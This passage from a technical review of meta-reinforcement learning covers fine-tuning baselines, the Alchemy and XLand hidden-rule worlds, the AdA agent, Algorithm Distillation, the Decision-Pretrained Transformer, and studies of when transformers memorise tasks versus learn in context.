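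Mandi and colleagues recommended that future work on meta-reinforcement learning include multi-task training with fine-tuning as a baseline. Some later studies adopted this method and examined how best to apply it. *Learning to Modulate pre-trained Models in RL* (2023), for example, pretrains a model on 40 Meta-World tasks and compares ways of fine-tuning it on ten others.

*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) compares the two approaches in agents that imitate another policy from a few examples. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in most conditions, and pretraining on several environments usually beat pretraining on one. However, updating only the last layer was worse than training from scratch, so the earlier half-cheetah results, where updating only that layer was enough, may not generalize.

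In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) overcame the shortage of training tasks with a program that generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each puzzle, a green shape has to touch a blue one and avoid red ones. The agent sees the whole scene, so it doesn't need a memory. They trained the agent for 5 billion steps on random puzzles, then fine-tuned it on difficult hand-made ones. It usually learned these faster than an agent trained from scratch, but it was slower on one level with thrusters.

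In the most striking case, a car had to back away from its goal to get enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained from scratch never succeeded in a billion steps. The pretrained agent succeeded in about 5 percent of attempts before any practice, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. At a 5 percent success rate, a batch of twenty attempts has a 64 percent chance of including a success for the policy gradient to reinforce. Pretraining made this kind of difference on only two of the 74 hand-made levels. Matthews and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, not with meta-learning, so their results support fine-tuning as a baseline but don't show whether it beats meta-learning.

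More varied pretraining may make it harder for an agent to keep learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained agents on ten task distributions in succession. In their grid world, Banyan, an agent has to combine objects in the right order to make a goal object. With 16 layouts and 16 types of recipe per distribution, the agent's success rate at the end of training on each distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, the agent began every new distribution at about the level it had reached on the previous one, but it ended the tenth at only 0.81.

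Over the same period, the agent with the most varied training improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first distribution, even though it was no longer practising those tasks. Seth and colleagues conclude that it kept learning what all the tasks had in common at the expense of what was specific to the new ones. This doesn't contradict the results on single test tasks, because each stage in this study contained many tasks and the agent could not specialize in one. The plateau also appeared in Kinetix, and it persisted with larger networks, with a transformer memory, and with continued practice on old tasks.

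## Discovering hidden rules: Alchemy and XLand

PEARL may have failed on unfamiliar robot tasks because it had always been able to tell from the picture which task it was in. DeepMind built two simulated worlds, Alchemy (2021) and the second version of XLand (2023), where every task has its own hidden rules. An agent with fixed weights can discover these rules only by experimenting. An agent trained on XLand learned to do this, but the agents trained on Alchemy did not, even for tasks like those in training.

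### Stones, potions and 167,424 chemistries

Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, presented a video game about turning cheap stones into valuable ones. The player stands at a table with a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows its value of −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone into a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. Dropping the stone into the cauldron earns its points. A round lasts 60 seconds, and a game has ten rounds, each with new stones and potions. (The papers on both worlds call one attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage.)

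The effects of the potions depend on the game's "chemistry", which stays the same for all ten rounds. Every chemistry is based on a cube. Each of the eight possible stones sits at one corner $\mathbf{c}$, whose three coordinates are each −1 or 1, and a potion moves the stone along an edge:

$$\mathbf{c}\leftarrow\mathbf{c}+2\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is 1 or −1 in one coordinate and 0 in the other two. The stone does not move if it is already at that end of the cube or if the chemistry lacks that edge. The corner $(1,1,1)$ is worth 15 points, and every other corner is worth the sum of its coordinates.

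There are 109 possible sets of edges, 48 ways to match the six potion colours to directions, and 32 ways to match appearances to corners. This gives 109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424 chemistries.

Some regularities hold in every chemistry. A potion colour works in the same direction everywhere on the cube, and the colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green. Suppose a chemistry has no missing edges, each potion changes a single feature, and a player sees green turn a purple stone blue. A player who knows the regularities can infer that green turns every purple stone blue, whatever its size and shape, and does nothing to blue stones, while red does the reverse. This settles 16 of the 48 combinations of stone and potion colour. Two more successful experiments, one with each of the other pairs, settle the rest, whereas a player who ignores the regularities has to test the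 combinations one at a time.

Wang and colleagues wrote an "ideal observer" that has this knowledge built in. It tracks every chemistry that fits its observations and searches through all actions and outcomes for the plan with the highest expected score in the current round. It is not strictly Bayes-optimal for the whole game, because it never gives up points in one round to learn something useful for the next. Wang and colleagues found that this makes little difference, since a single round usually rules out most chemistries.

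### Scores close to random mixing

The researchers trained two agents for 20 billion steps each. One used the IMPALA algorithm with a recurrent memory, and the other used V-MPO with a transformer memory. They then fixed the weights and averaged the scores over 1,000 games.

| Player | Points per game |
|---|---|
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |
| Transformer agent | 156.2 |
| Transformer agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
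| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle, told the chemistry | 288.5 |

The random heuristic ignores the rules and dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points or the potions run out, then moves on to another stone. The transformer agent's score was only 8 percent of the way from this heuristic's score to the ideal observer's, and IMPALA scored below the heuristic. The oracle scores just 4 points more than the ideal observer, so a player who knows the regularities loses very little by having to discover the chemistry.

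The agents had failed to learn to infer the task, even on familiar tasks. The test games came from the same distribution as the training games, and over about 4.4 million training games the agents had met each chemistry about 26 times on average.

One possible reason was that the three-dimensional game is hard to see and move around in. Wang and colleagues therefore made a symbolic version, in which the agent receives a list of the features of all stones and potions and names a stone and a container to put it in. The transformer agent scored no better on this version.

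### Information the agent had but did not use

Three further measurements support the view that the agent was mixing more or less at random. The simplest is the number of potions used. The ideal observer experiments in the first round and needs fewer potions by the tenth. The transformer agent used more potions than the ideal observer in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds.

The researchers also measured how much the agent's experiments had revealed. At the end of the first round and of the game, they counted the chemistries that the ideal observer would still consider possible after seeing the agent's actions and their results, and took the logarithm. The result starts at about 17.4 bits, when all 167,424 chemistries are possible, and is zero when only one remains. The agent's haphazard dipping narrowed the possibilities effectively, so its history contained most of what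 it needed to know about the chemistry, but its play did not reflect this.

Finally, Wang and colleagues wrote two artificial players that look one step ahead and favour actions with higher expected value. Only one has the rule that potions come in opposite pairs built in. That player better predicted the ideal observer's choices, while the player without the rule better predicted those of both the random heuristic and the transformer agent. This comparison tests only one of the regularities, but its result agrees with the other measurements.

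### What raised the score

To find out what the agent lacked, the researchers gave it various kinds of help. In the symbolic version, an agent that received the full chemistry as an extra input scored almost as high as the ideal observer, so it could plan once it knew the rules. An agent that received only the ideal observer's current belief scored a little lower, but it used fewer potions in later rounds and took advantage of the pairs. Neither result counts as solving Alchemy, because the extra input contained what the agent was supposed to infer.

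In the three-dimensional version, the same inputs helped less until the agent also received the symbolic description of the table. The agent could evidently carry out the longer sequences of movements but had trouble connecting facts about the chemistry with what it saw.

In the most revealing experiment, the agent's input stayed the same, but during training the network also had to predict how many stones had each feature and how many potions there were of each colour. In the symbolic version, this brought the score close to the ideal observer's without any help at test time. The counts follow directly from the input and contain no information about the chemistry, so the agent must have worked out the chemistry itself. Having the network predict the chemistry instead helped less and made training slower and less reliable. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting the chemistry may be as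 hard as playing well.

The network and its memory were thus large enough for symbolic Alchemy, but training on reward alone had not taught the agent to use them well. RL² had a similar problem on the longest slot-machine games, where it could learn near-optimal play by imitation but did not learn it from reward alone.

### Learning to predict, then searching

Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, did much better on the symbolic version by separating inference from action. They recorded a million games of random play and trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from the history. To predict what a potion will do, the network has to use what earlier potions did in the same game.

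The agent had no trained policy. Before every action, it used the transformer to simulate possible continuations and built a tree of them, extending the most promising branches. Where the network was unsure of a potion's effect, the tree branched into several sampled outcomes, so the search could find that an experiment now would pay off later. The score depended heavily on the number of times the search extended the tree:

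| Extensions per action | 100 | 500 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points per game | 79.3 | 161.8 | 207.1 | 220.5 | 229.5 | 251.5 |

The highest score was 76 percent of the way from the random heuristic to the ideal observer. But with a small search, the agent did far worse than random mixing, so accurate predictions alone were not enough to perform well.

The transformer's weights stayed fixed during play, so the agent adapted in context, using search instead of a policy to choose actions. It also needed far less training data than the symbolic agent of Wang and colleagues, who report a billion training games, although 20 billion steps at 200 steps per game would make 100 million. But Pinon and colleagues needed much more computation during play. With 1,250 extensions per action, 250 games took three hours.

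The type of memory mattered too. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network raised the part of the prediction error due to uncertainty about the chemistry from 0.066 to 0.11.

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) turns Alchemy into a prediction problem with no acting. A network sees examples of potions changing stones and has to predict another result. The study reserves 100,000 chemistries for testing, so unlike the original games, it tests the network on unseen chemistries. It also uses a revised symbolic version of Alchemy that addresses a bias in the original one.

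### XLand and its production rules

Alchemy helped inspire the rules of XLand, a much larger three-dimensional world of ramps, plateaus and movable objects. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) used XLand to train AdA (Adaptive Agent). The player has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and earns a reward at every moment the goal is satisfied.

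The second version of XLand added *production rules*, each with a condition and a list of new objects that appear when the condition is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The player can see the goal, but the task may hide entire rules, or only the objects or type of contact that a rule requires.

The task generator first draws a goal, then adds a chain of one to four rules that produce the objects the goal requires. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some "dead-end" rules, which turn useful objects into useless ones and can make the goal unreachable until the next attempt. A player who tries every combination therefore risks failing the attempt, whereas in Alchemy random mixing still earned half of the ideal observer's score.

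With three colours, four shapes and at most five rules, XLand has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. AdA's training pool held 25 billion of them, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games, each consisting of a goal and a set of rules.

Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA trained on series of one to six attempts and later faced series of up to thirteen.

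### Memory, curriculum and a teacher

AdA is in principle a much larger RL², and Hoppmann and Scholz present it as the end point of the work that began with MAML and RL². Bauer and colleagues had to add several things to make the method work in XLand.

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores intermediate results from earlier steps and attends to them later. Each of its six layers can attend to 300 stored steps. Because those stored results contain information from further back, the memory can in theory reach $6\times300=1{,}800$ steps, enough for six of the longest attempts. An ordinary recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt. Adding attention over the network's own past states recovered most of the transformer's advantage, so adaptation seems to depend mainly on access to specific earlier moments.

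The curriculum chooses which tasks the agent practises. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, and training on a uniform random sample gave much worse results. A simple remedy is to keep a task only if a player that does nothing fails at it, the agent doesn't yet do too well on it, and the agent's results vary from one try to the next.

Prioritised level replay, which worked better still, keeps an archive of the 1,000 most useful tasks and trains only on those. It judges usefulness by how badly the agent predicts its own reward:

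$$\text{usefulness}=\text{average of }\bigl|\,r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-v_t\,\bigr|\text{ over the last attempt}$$

Here $v_t$ is the future reward that the agent predicts at step $t$. If the agent always fails and expects to fail, or always succeeds exactly as predicted, all the terms are zero and the task drops out. The formula uses only the last attempt because poor predictions are normal during early exploration. As AdA improved, the archive filled with harder tasks, including ones with more rules, although the formula has no term for difficulty.

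Large networks also needed a teacher. For the first 4 billion steps, AdA learned partly by imitating the action probabilities of a smaller agent already trained in XLand. Without this *distillation*, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million, but with it the larger one was clearly better. Even a student the same size as its teacher outperformed it after the same total amount of experience. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks form poor internal representations early in training that are hard to correct later.

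The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps and was still improving at the end. Training it and its teacher took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

### Held-out tasks and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 computer-generated tasks and 30 hand-designed ones. Since the achievable reward differs between tasks, they divided AdA's reward in the last attempt by that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA with fixed weights did as well as the fine-tuned copy.

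With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80 percent of the generated tasks. The largest gain came with the second attempt. Although AdA was trained for repeated attempts, it did as well on the first attempt as an agent trained only on single attempts.

In one of the hand-designed tasks, *Wrong Pair Disappears*, the player has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from a certain pair of objects, and another destroys objects needed to make it. In its first attempts, AdA tried different pairs and sometimes could no longer make the cube. Once it had found the right pair, it collected those objects directly and gradually shortened its route. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as high as the fine-tuned copy. The landscape doesn't show which pair is correct, so a robot could not do this just by recognising a familiar landscape.

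However, AdA did not adjust its exploration to the number of attempts. It received the number of attempts left as input, but scored the same on the first of eight attempts as when it had only one. An agent with seven more attempts might sacrifice reward at first to learn more. Bauer and colleagues note that this may not increase total reward in XLand, or that training may have discouraged it by counting rewards from every attempt and giving later rewards less weight.

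One hundred people also played the hand-designed tasks. They first practised on 23 other tasks, then played each test task once, with one to eight attempts at it. Both the people and AdA improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. This supports the claim in the paper's title that AdA adapts on a human timescale. It does not show that AdA is a better learner overall, because AdA had trained on XLand for 100 billion steps and the human players complained of lag.

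AdA's unseen test tasks required it to discover new combinations of familiar parts. No test task had the same goal and rules as a training task, and the generated tests used new landscapes. However, the generated tests were drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and all the tests used the same colours, shapes and kinds of rule as in training. This is a much broader change than giving a half-cheetah a new target speed, but it does not show that AdA can adapt to a world with different parts.

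### Size, memory and the number of tasks

Bauer and colleagues then varied one factor at a time, usually in smaller agents. Among Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters, larger ones scored higher after the same number of training steps. The gain was larger on harder tasks. It also grew with the number of attempts, so size helped adaptation more than first-attempt performance. When the researchers held total computation constant, a network with 57 million parameters did best, though they suspect that inefficient code put the largest networks at a disadvantage.

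Extending the memory's theoretical reach from 1,800 to 4,200 steps also raised the agent's score, even though five attempts last at most 1,500 steps. Apparently, the network can more easily look up an earlier moment directly than recover it from intermediate results.

A longer memory helped only if training required the agent to use it. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about thirteen. Agents trained on up to 24 attempts, with their memory extended to 7,200 steps, kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play. Extending the memory alone made no difference.

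Increasing the task pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also improved the scores, especially for the larger of two networks. The variety of tasks mattered too. With many landscapes, scores kept rising as transformers grew to at least 75 million parameters, but when every task took place in the same empty room, scores fell above 42 million. The agents in this comparison had different teachers, so the landscapes may not be the only cause of the difference.

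### Where AdA failed

In *Spacer Tool*, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. People managed this, but AdA did not. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. AdA also failed *Transform to Transport*, which has the same restriction but requires the player to turn one object into something safe to carry and change it back at the destination.

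For some tasks, Bauer and colleagues let an expert control AdA's body in the first attempt, so that its memory contained a demonstration. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but it could use simple ones. For example, it had a habit of walking to a black cube on the left even when the goal was a yellow one on the right, but after one human demonstration it went to the correct cube. When a solution involved three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them.

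Demonstrations did not help with *Spacer Tool* or *Transform to Transport*, and the fine-tuned copy of AdA also failed on both. Adapting the weights was no better than adapting in context on these tasks, possibly because neither agent ever reached the reward. The researchers think the tasks may be too far from the training distribution.

### Fine-tuning the first XLand agents

AdA's predecessor adapted to difficult tasks mainly through its weights. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games in the first version of XLand, which had no production rules. The games had one to three players, and each player could see its own goal. An agent had a single attempt of 900 steps, or two minutes. It never received its reward as an input, so it had to judge from the picture whether it had reached the goal.

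These agents could already experiment a little within an attempt. In one task, an agent had to place a purple cube close to two other cubes while keeping those two apart. It moved the cubes around for about 50 seconds until it found an arrangement that worked, then left them there. In another task, an agent could reach a higher floor only by building a ramp, which training had never required. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up.

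The agent also carried assumptions from training into other unfamiliar tasks. When a chasm separated it from its goal, it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no inescapable places, so it had never needed to learn to avoid them.

Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent on a selection of hand-designed tasks for 100 million steps each, about 30 minutes of computing. They compared the results with a limit of 900 points, which would require satisfying the goal at every step:

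| Agent | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Pretrained, without fine-tuning | 39% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 77% |

No player can reach 900 points, because it takes time to get to the objects, so the true shares of the best possible score are higher. Training from scratch earned nothing on most of the tasks. Fine-tuning raised the reward on every task, by 340 percent on average. Since the overall share only doubled, the largest relative gains were presumably on tasks where the agent had scored very little before. In one of these, the agent had to lure another player to a particular floor. It failed completely before fine-tuning but succeeded reliably afterward.

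The 30 minutes of computing cover 100 million steps, which would take about 154 days in real time at 900 steps per two minutes. Thirteen attempts by AdA take less than nine minutes.

This does not mean that AdA's approach is 25,000 times as efficient. The 2021 agents saw no rewards, had only one attempt, and used a different network. Their tests had no production rules, and many involved opponents. The scores also mean different things, because Stooke and colleagues divided by a theoretical limit and Bauer and colleagues by the reward of a fine-tuned agent. A controlled comparison would give one pretrained agent the same unfamiliar tasks twice, once with fixed weights and once with gradient updates, and plot both scores against the amount of experience.

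### Why AdA experimented and the Alchemy agent did not

Alchemy and the second version of XLand both reward a player for discovering hidden rules, and both studies used a Transformer-XL trained by reinforcement learning. The type of memory therefore can't explain the different results. Training length alone can't explain them either, since some of the agents that adapted in XLand had trained for 25 billion steps, not many more than the 20 billion used in Alchemy. Other differences between the studies are more likely to explain the results.

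| | Alchemy | AdA |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 167,424 chemistries | 25 billion tasks |
| Choice of tasks | random | curriculum |
| Between attempts | new stones and potions | same starting state |
| Careless experiments | use up potions | can make the goal unreachable |
| Teacher | none in the symbolic version; in 3D, one trained on a single chemistry | a smaller agent trained on many tasks |

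A plausible explanation is that random mixing scores too well in Alchemy, at about 146 points. An agent that has learned this strategy must then understand several regularities at once before experimenting raises its score. In XLand, careless mixing can lead to dead ends, and the easiest tasks contain a single rule, so the curriculum can start with those and move on to longer chains. Alchemy's chemistries don't vary as much in difficulty, though Wang and colleagues note that holding parts of the chemistry fixed would simplify the game.

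XLand may also be easier than Alchemy once the agent has found a solution. Because the world resets to the same state, AdA can repeat what worked and do it faster. In Alchemy, the next round has different stones and potions, so the agent has to work out what the earlier results imply for them. AdA's success therefore shows that it can find and reuse a solution, but is weaker evidence that it forms general knowledge of a task's rules.

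The difference between the agents' teachers supports the same conclusion. In three-dimensional Alchemy, the agent began by imitating a teacher that had practised a single chemistry and so never had to infer anything. AdA's teacher had trained on repeated attempts at many tasks.

The effect of the number of tasks is harder to judge. More tasks helped AdA, but even its smaller pool had 200 million tasks, over a thousand times the number of chemistries in Alchemy. The Alchemy agent played badly even on chemistries it had trained on, so its problem was not overfitting to too few of them. A small pool could still matter if it makes some other strategy easier to learn than inference. But in symbolic Alchemy, adding prediction tasks brought the agent close to the ideal observer without any increase in the number of chemistries, so a larger pool was not necessary there.

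Neither study tested these explanations against each other. Doing so would require adding AdA's ingredients to an Alchemy agent one by one, and few laboratories could afford such experiments at AdA's scale. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) is a cheaper, open-source grid world with hidden rules and goals like XLand's, and it runs at millions of steps per second on graphics processors. *XLand-100B* (2024) credits it with making research on large task distributions much more accessible, after years in which most studies used either very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones.

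## Transformers trained on records of learning

AdA needed 100 billion steps of its own trial and error to learn how to experiment. In the earlier slot-machine tests, RL² learned to play the longest games better by imitation than from reward, which suggested a shortcut. Algorithm Distillation (2022) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (2023) both use imitation. Each records experience on many tasks and trains a transformer to predict actions, much as a language model learns to predict words. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and the agent adapts in context.

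### Copying another agent's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, begin by training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on one task, from random weights until it has mastered the task. They save every observation, action and reward along the way, and repeat this with a fresh agent on each of many tasks. Then they cut these *learning histories* into stretches that span several episodes, and train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it. The loss is

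$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\bigl(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\bigr)$$

where $n$ numbers the training tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far and $o_t$ is the current observation. On a test task, the transformer starts with an empty context. It picks an action, and the action, the reward and the next observation join the context for the next choice.

Dark Room, one of the test environments, shows why this can produce an agent that improves. It is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent observes only its own position, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The source agent wanders early in its learning history and walks straight to the goal later on, so the best prediction for a given square changes over time. To predict well, the transformer has to infer from the context how good the source agent currently is and which moves have earned a reward. Because the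 source agent keeps improving, the best prediction is on average a slightly better policy than the one in the context. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, its context fills with slightly better play, which improves its next predictions.

A control experiment supports this account. Laskin and colleagues trained an otherwise identical transformer only on expert episodes, which contain no improvement to copy. In most settings it failed to explore or improve. When they filled the context with episodes from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained transformer stayed roughly at that agent's level, while Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was near-optimal.

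The distilled agent also adapted to tasks absent from its training data. In a variant of Dark Room, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2=6{,}561$ possible tasks. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, and the agent became near-optimal on test tasks that were mostly new. However, these tasks were new combinations of familiar key and door positions. If training used close to 2,000 tasks, each of the 81 key positions appeared about 25 times. In the dark rooms, the agent matched the final performance of an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and in a three-dimensional maze with camera images, it came within 13 percent.

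Laskin and colleagues found that the context had to hold two to four episodes for the agent to learn near-optimally. With a context this short, the transformer is unlikely to be running the source algorithm step for step, because that algorithm accumulates small weight changes over its whole training. The distilled agent also needed less experience to learn than its source did. One reason is that the source algorithm ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience, while each saved history records the progress of a single copy. Keeping only every tenth episode of a history also gives the transformer a faster rate of improvement to imitate.

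### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) without learning histories. To make each training example, they draw a task and collect a dataset $D$ of steps in it, which may come from random actions. They then pick a state $s$ independently of $D$ and look up the best action $a^\star$ for that state in that task. The transformer learns to predict $a^\star$ from $D$ and $s$.

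This requires knowing the best action in every training task. Lee and colleagues found that DPT performed almost as well when they instead used the actions of agents trained with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. In that test, DPT adapted better than Algorithm Distillation, though both learned from the same PPO data. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one case of a general scheme, in which one algorithm gathers the context and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate.

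On a test task, the context can be a fixed dataset or can start empty and grow as the agent acts. DPT never practises exploring in training, yet it explores, because of what its predictions mean when it is unsure of the task. The best possible prediction is

$$P(a^\star\mid s,D)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid D)\,\pi^\star_M(a^\star\mid s)$$

where $\pi^\star_M$ is the best policy for task $M$ and $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of that task given the data. Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking the best action for it. That is posterior sampling, the method that searched the hidden-goal grid less efficiently than VariBAD. The transformer never computes a list of tasks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the three moves, forming a posterior, sampling a task from it and following that task's best policy, as implicit in a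 single prediction.

In the earlier example, each of the two slot machines had one arm with a win rate of 0.9 and one with a win rate of 0.1, in opposite orders. After one win on arm 1, the probability that arm 1 is the better arm is 90 percent. An ideal DPT in this situation therefore pulls arm 1 nine times out of ten, while the Bayes-optimal player always pulls it.

In tasks with longer episodes, posterior sampling keeps one guess about the task for the whole episode. If the goal is equally likely to be at the left or the right end of a corridor, an agent that draws a new guess at every step will go back and forth in the middle. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT matches posterior sampling if the transformer also receives the states and actions of the current episode, with the actions treated as if they were optimal. After going left, it then predicts that left is the correct direction for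 this task. The proof assumes that the transformer fits the training distribution perfectly, and that the actions in $D$ depend on the task only through what the player had observed. The version they tested on tasks with longer episodes omits the extra input, so it only approximates posterior sampling there.

The experiments were small. On machines with five arms, DPT explored as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. In another test, the arms' average rewards depended on a few hidden numbers shared by all arms, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. DPT learned to use this structure even though its training datasets came from Thompson sampling, which ignores it. In a 10-by-10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given a dataset of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. When the dataset contained a single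 step onto the goal, DPT walked directly there.

### What each method inherits from its training tasks

In Algorithm Distillation the correct prediction does not depend on which tasks are common. The source agent does not know its task either, so its next action depends on the task only through its history:

$$P(a_t\mid h_t,M)=P(a_t\mid h_t)$$

A perfect copy of a general learning algorithm would work wherever the original works. In DPT, however, every prediction depends on the prior over training tasks through $P(M\mid D)$, the posterior probability of task $M$ given the data $D$.

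Laskin and colleagues tested whether agents had copied a learning algorithm or learned a prior over which arms are best. They used machines with ten arms and 100 pulls. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in the test. If one arm is best in each game, a player who has learned the training distribution starts out giving each odd arm a 19 percent chance of being best and each even arm 1 percent. RL² learns from reward, which encourages this bias, and it did badly in the test. Algorithm Distillation copied UCB, which does not favour any arm in advance, and did nearly as well as UCB. Machines that favoured even-numbered arms did appear in training, though rarely, so this was a milder test than an out-of-distribution task.

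The argument that the transformer will copy the learning procedure perfectly also assumes that it sees the source agent's full history. A window of a few episodes leaves out most of what the source agent had learned by that point. The transformer can then improve its predictions by recognising the task and recalling what a trained agent does in it. Training on this objective can therefore produce a transformer that copies the learning procedure, but doesn't guarantee it.

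The narrow prior causes the same trouble for DPT as for the ideal Bayesian player. On the machine with win rates of 0.6 and 0.8, which resembles neither training machine, an ideal DPT still samples both arms at first, but its belief becomes certain faster than the evidence justifies. The earlier random-walk calculation, with sampled actions, gives a probability of about 22 percent that it settles permanently on the worse arm. The Bayes-optimal player did so in 40 or 10 percent of games, depending on how it broke ties.

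The guarantee that Lee and colleagues derive has the same limit. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the expected reward that DPT loses over $K$ episodes is at most

$$C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$$

with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states and $A$ actions. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability in the test and its probability in training. If a test task had zero probability in training, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee says nothing.

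DPT found the 20 held-out goals in Dark Room, although all of them had zero probability in training. Posterior sampling doesn't explain this useful generalisation, because an exact Bayesian agent would never have guessed those squares. The trained network probably interpolated, since neighbouring squares call for almost the same routes.

### Recognising a task or learning it

A rising reward curve can come from task identification or from an in-context learning algorithm. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two in image classification by testing whether a network's accuracy rises as it sees more examples, and whether it also rises on tasks unlike those in training. A network that identifies tasks improves only on familiar ones.

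Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each task mixes the pixels of all images in its own random way and shuffles the labels, so a "3" might count as class 7. The transformer sees a series of labeled images and has to classify the next image. They trained separate transformers on different numbers of tasks and measured how much accuracy rose from the first prediction to the last.

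With few training tasks, the network memorised them all. It was accurate from the first image of a familiar task, and examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, its accuracy began to rise as it saw more examples in a series, but only on tasks from its training set. It improved on new tasks, including ones made from pictures of clothing instead of digits, only when it was large enough and had at least $2^{13}=8{,}192$ training tasks.

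After 99 examples, the best transformer correctly classified 74 percent of scrambled images of digits and 62 percent of scrambled images of clothing. Ordinary gradient descent on the same examples reached 70 and 51 percent. The transformer's learning was general only in a modest sense, since it reached just 19 percent on small colour photographs, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A recurrent network reached 25 percent on the digits. Kirsch and colleagues attribute such differences to how much memory a network can use for its next prediction, which mattered more than its number of weights.

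Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested whether the jump from memorising to generalising happens when the network runs out of room to memorise. They used a one-layer transformer and a collection of $K$ random items, each with one of two labels. The network sees 100 labelled items and has to label one of them again, either by remembering the label in its weights or by looking it up in the context. It memorised when $K$ was far below about 10,000 and learned to look the label up when $K$ was far above that. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random starting weights usually ended up using one method or the other, not a mixture.

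Their explanation is a race. In a simplified model, two numbers describe the look-up circuit. One of them, $\beta$, sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item, and the other, $w$, sets how strongly that item's label affects the answer. Early in training they grow as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\bigl(e^{\beta}-c_2w\bigr),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context and $c_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The important factor is $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising part of the network still gives to the wrong label. As memorising succeeds, $c_1$ falls towards zero, little error remains to correct, and both numbers stop growing. A larger collection takes longer to memorise, which gives the look-up circuit time to form. Because $w$ and $\beta$ speed up each other's growth, it forms suddenly after a long wait.

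So the network in this experiment had learned to generalise before it ran out of capacity. Nguyen and Reddy add that other architectures may be limited by capacity instead. They also found that the look-up ability can fade during long training if the training penalises large weights more heavily in the attention part of the network than elsewhere.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both limits in one system. Their two-layer transformer reads a sequence of states produced by one of $K$ random Markov chains and predicts the next state. It can identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, or it can count which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The researchers traced these two methods to different circuits. To identify the chain, the network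 condenses the whole sequence into a description of the chain, which guides the computation in its later layers. To count, it finds earlier occurrences of the current state and collects the states that came next.

Below a lower threshold in $K$, the identifying circuit forms first. Above a higher threshold, the network apparently can't store the chains reliably and keeps counting indefinitely. Between the two, it learns to count and later switches to identification, which lowers its error on the training chains but makes its predictions on new ones much worse. The closer $K$ is to the higher threshold, the longer the network generalises before switching. Training for longer on the same tasks can therefore turn a network that generalises to new tasks into one that only recognises the tasks it was trained on.

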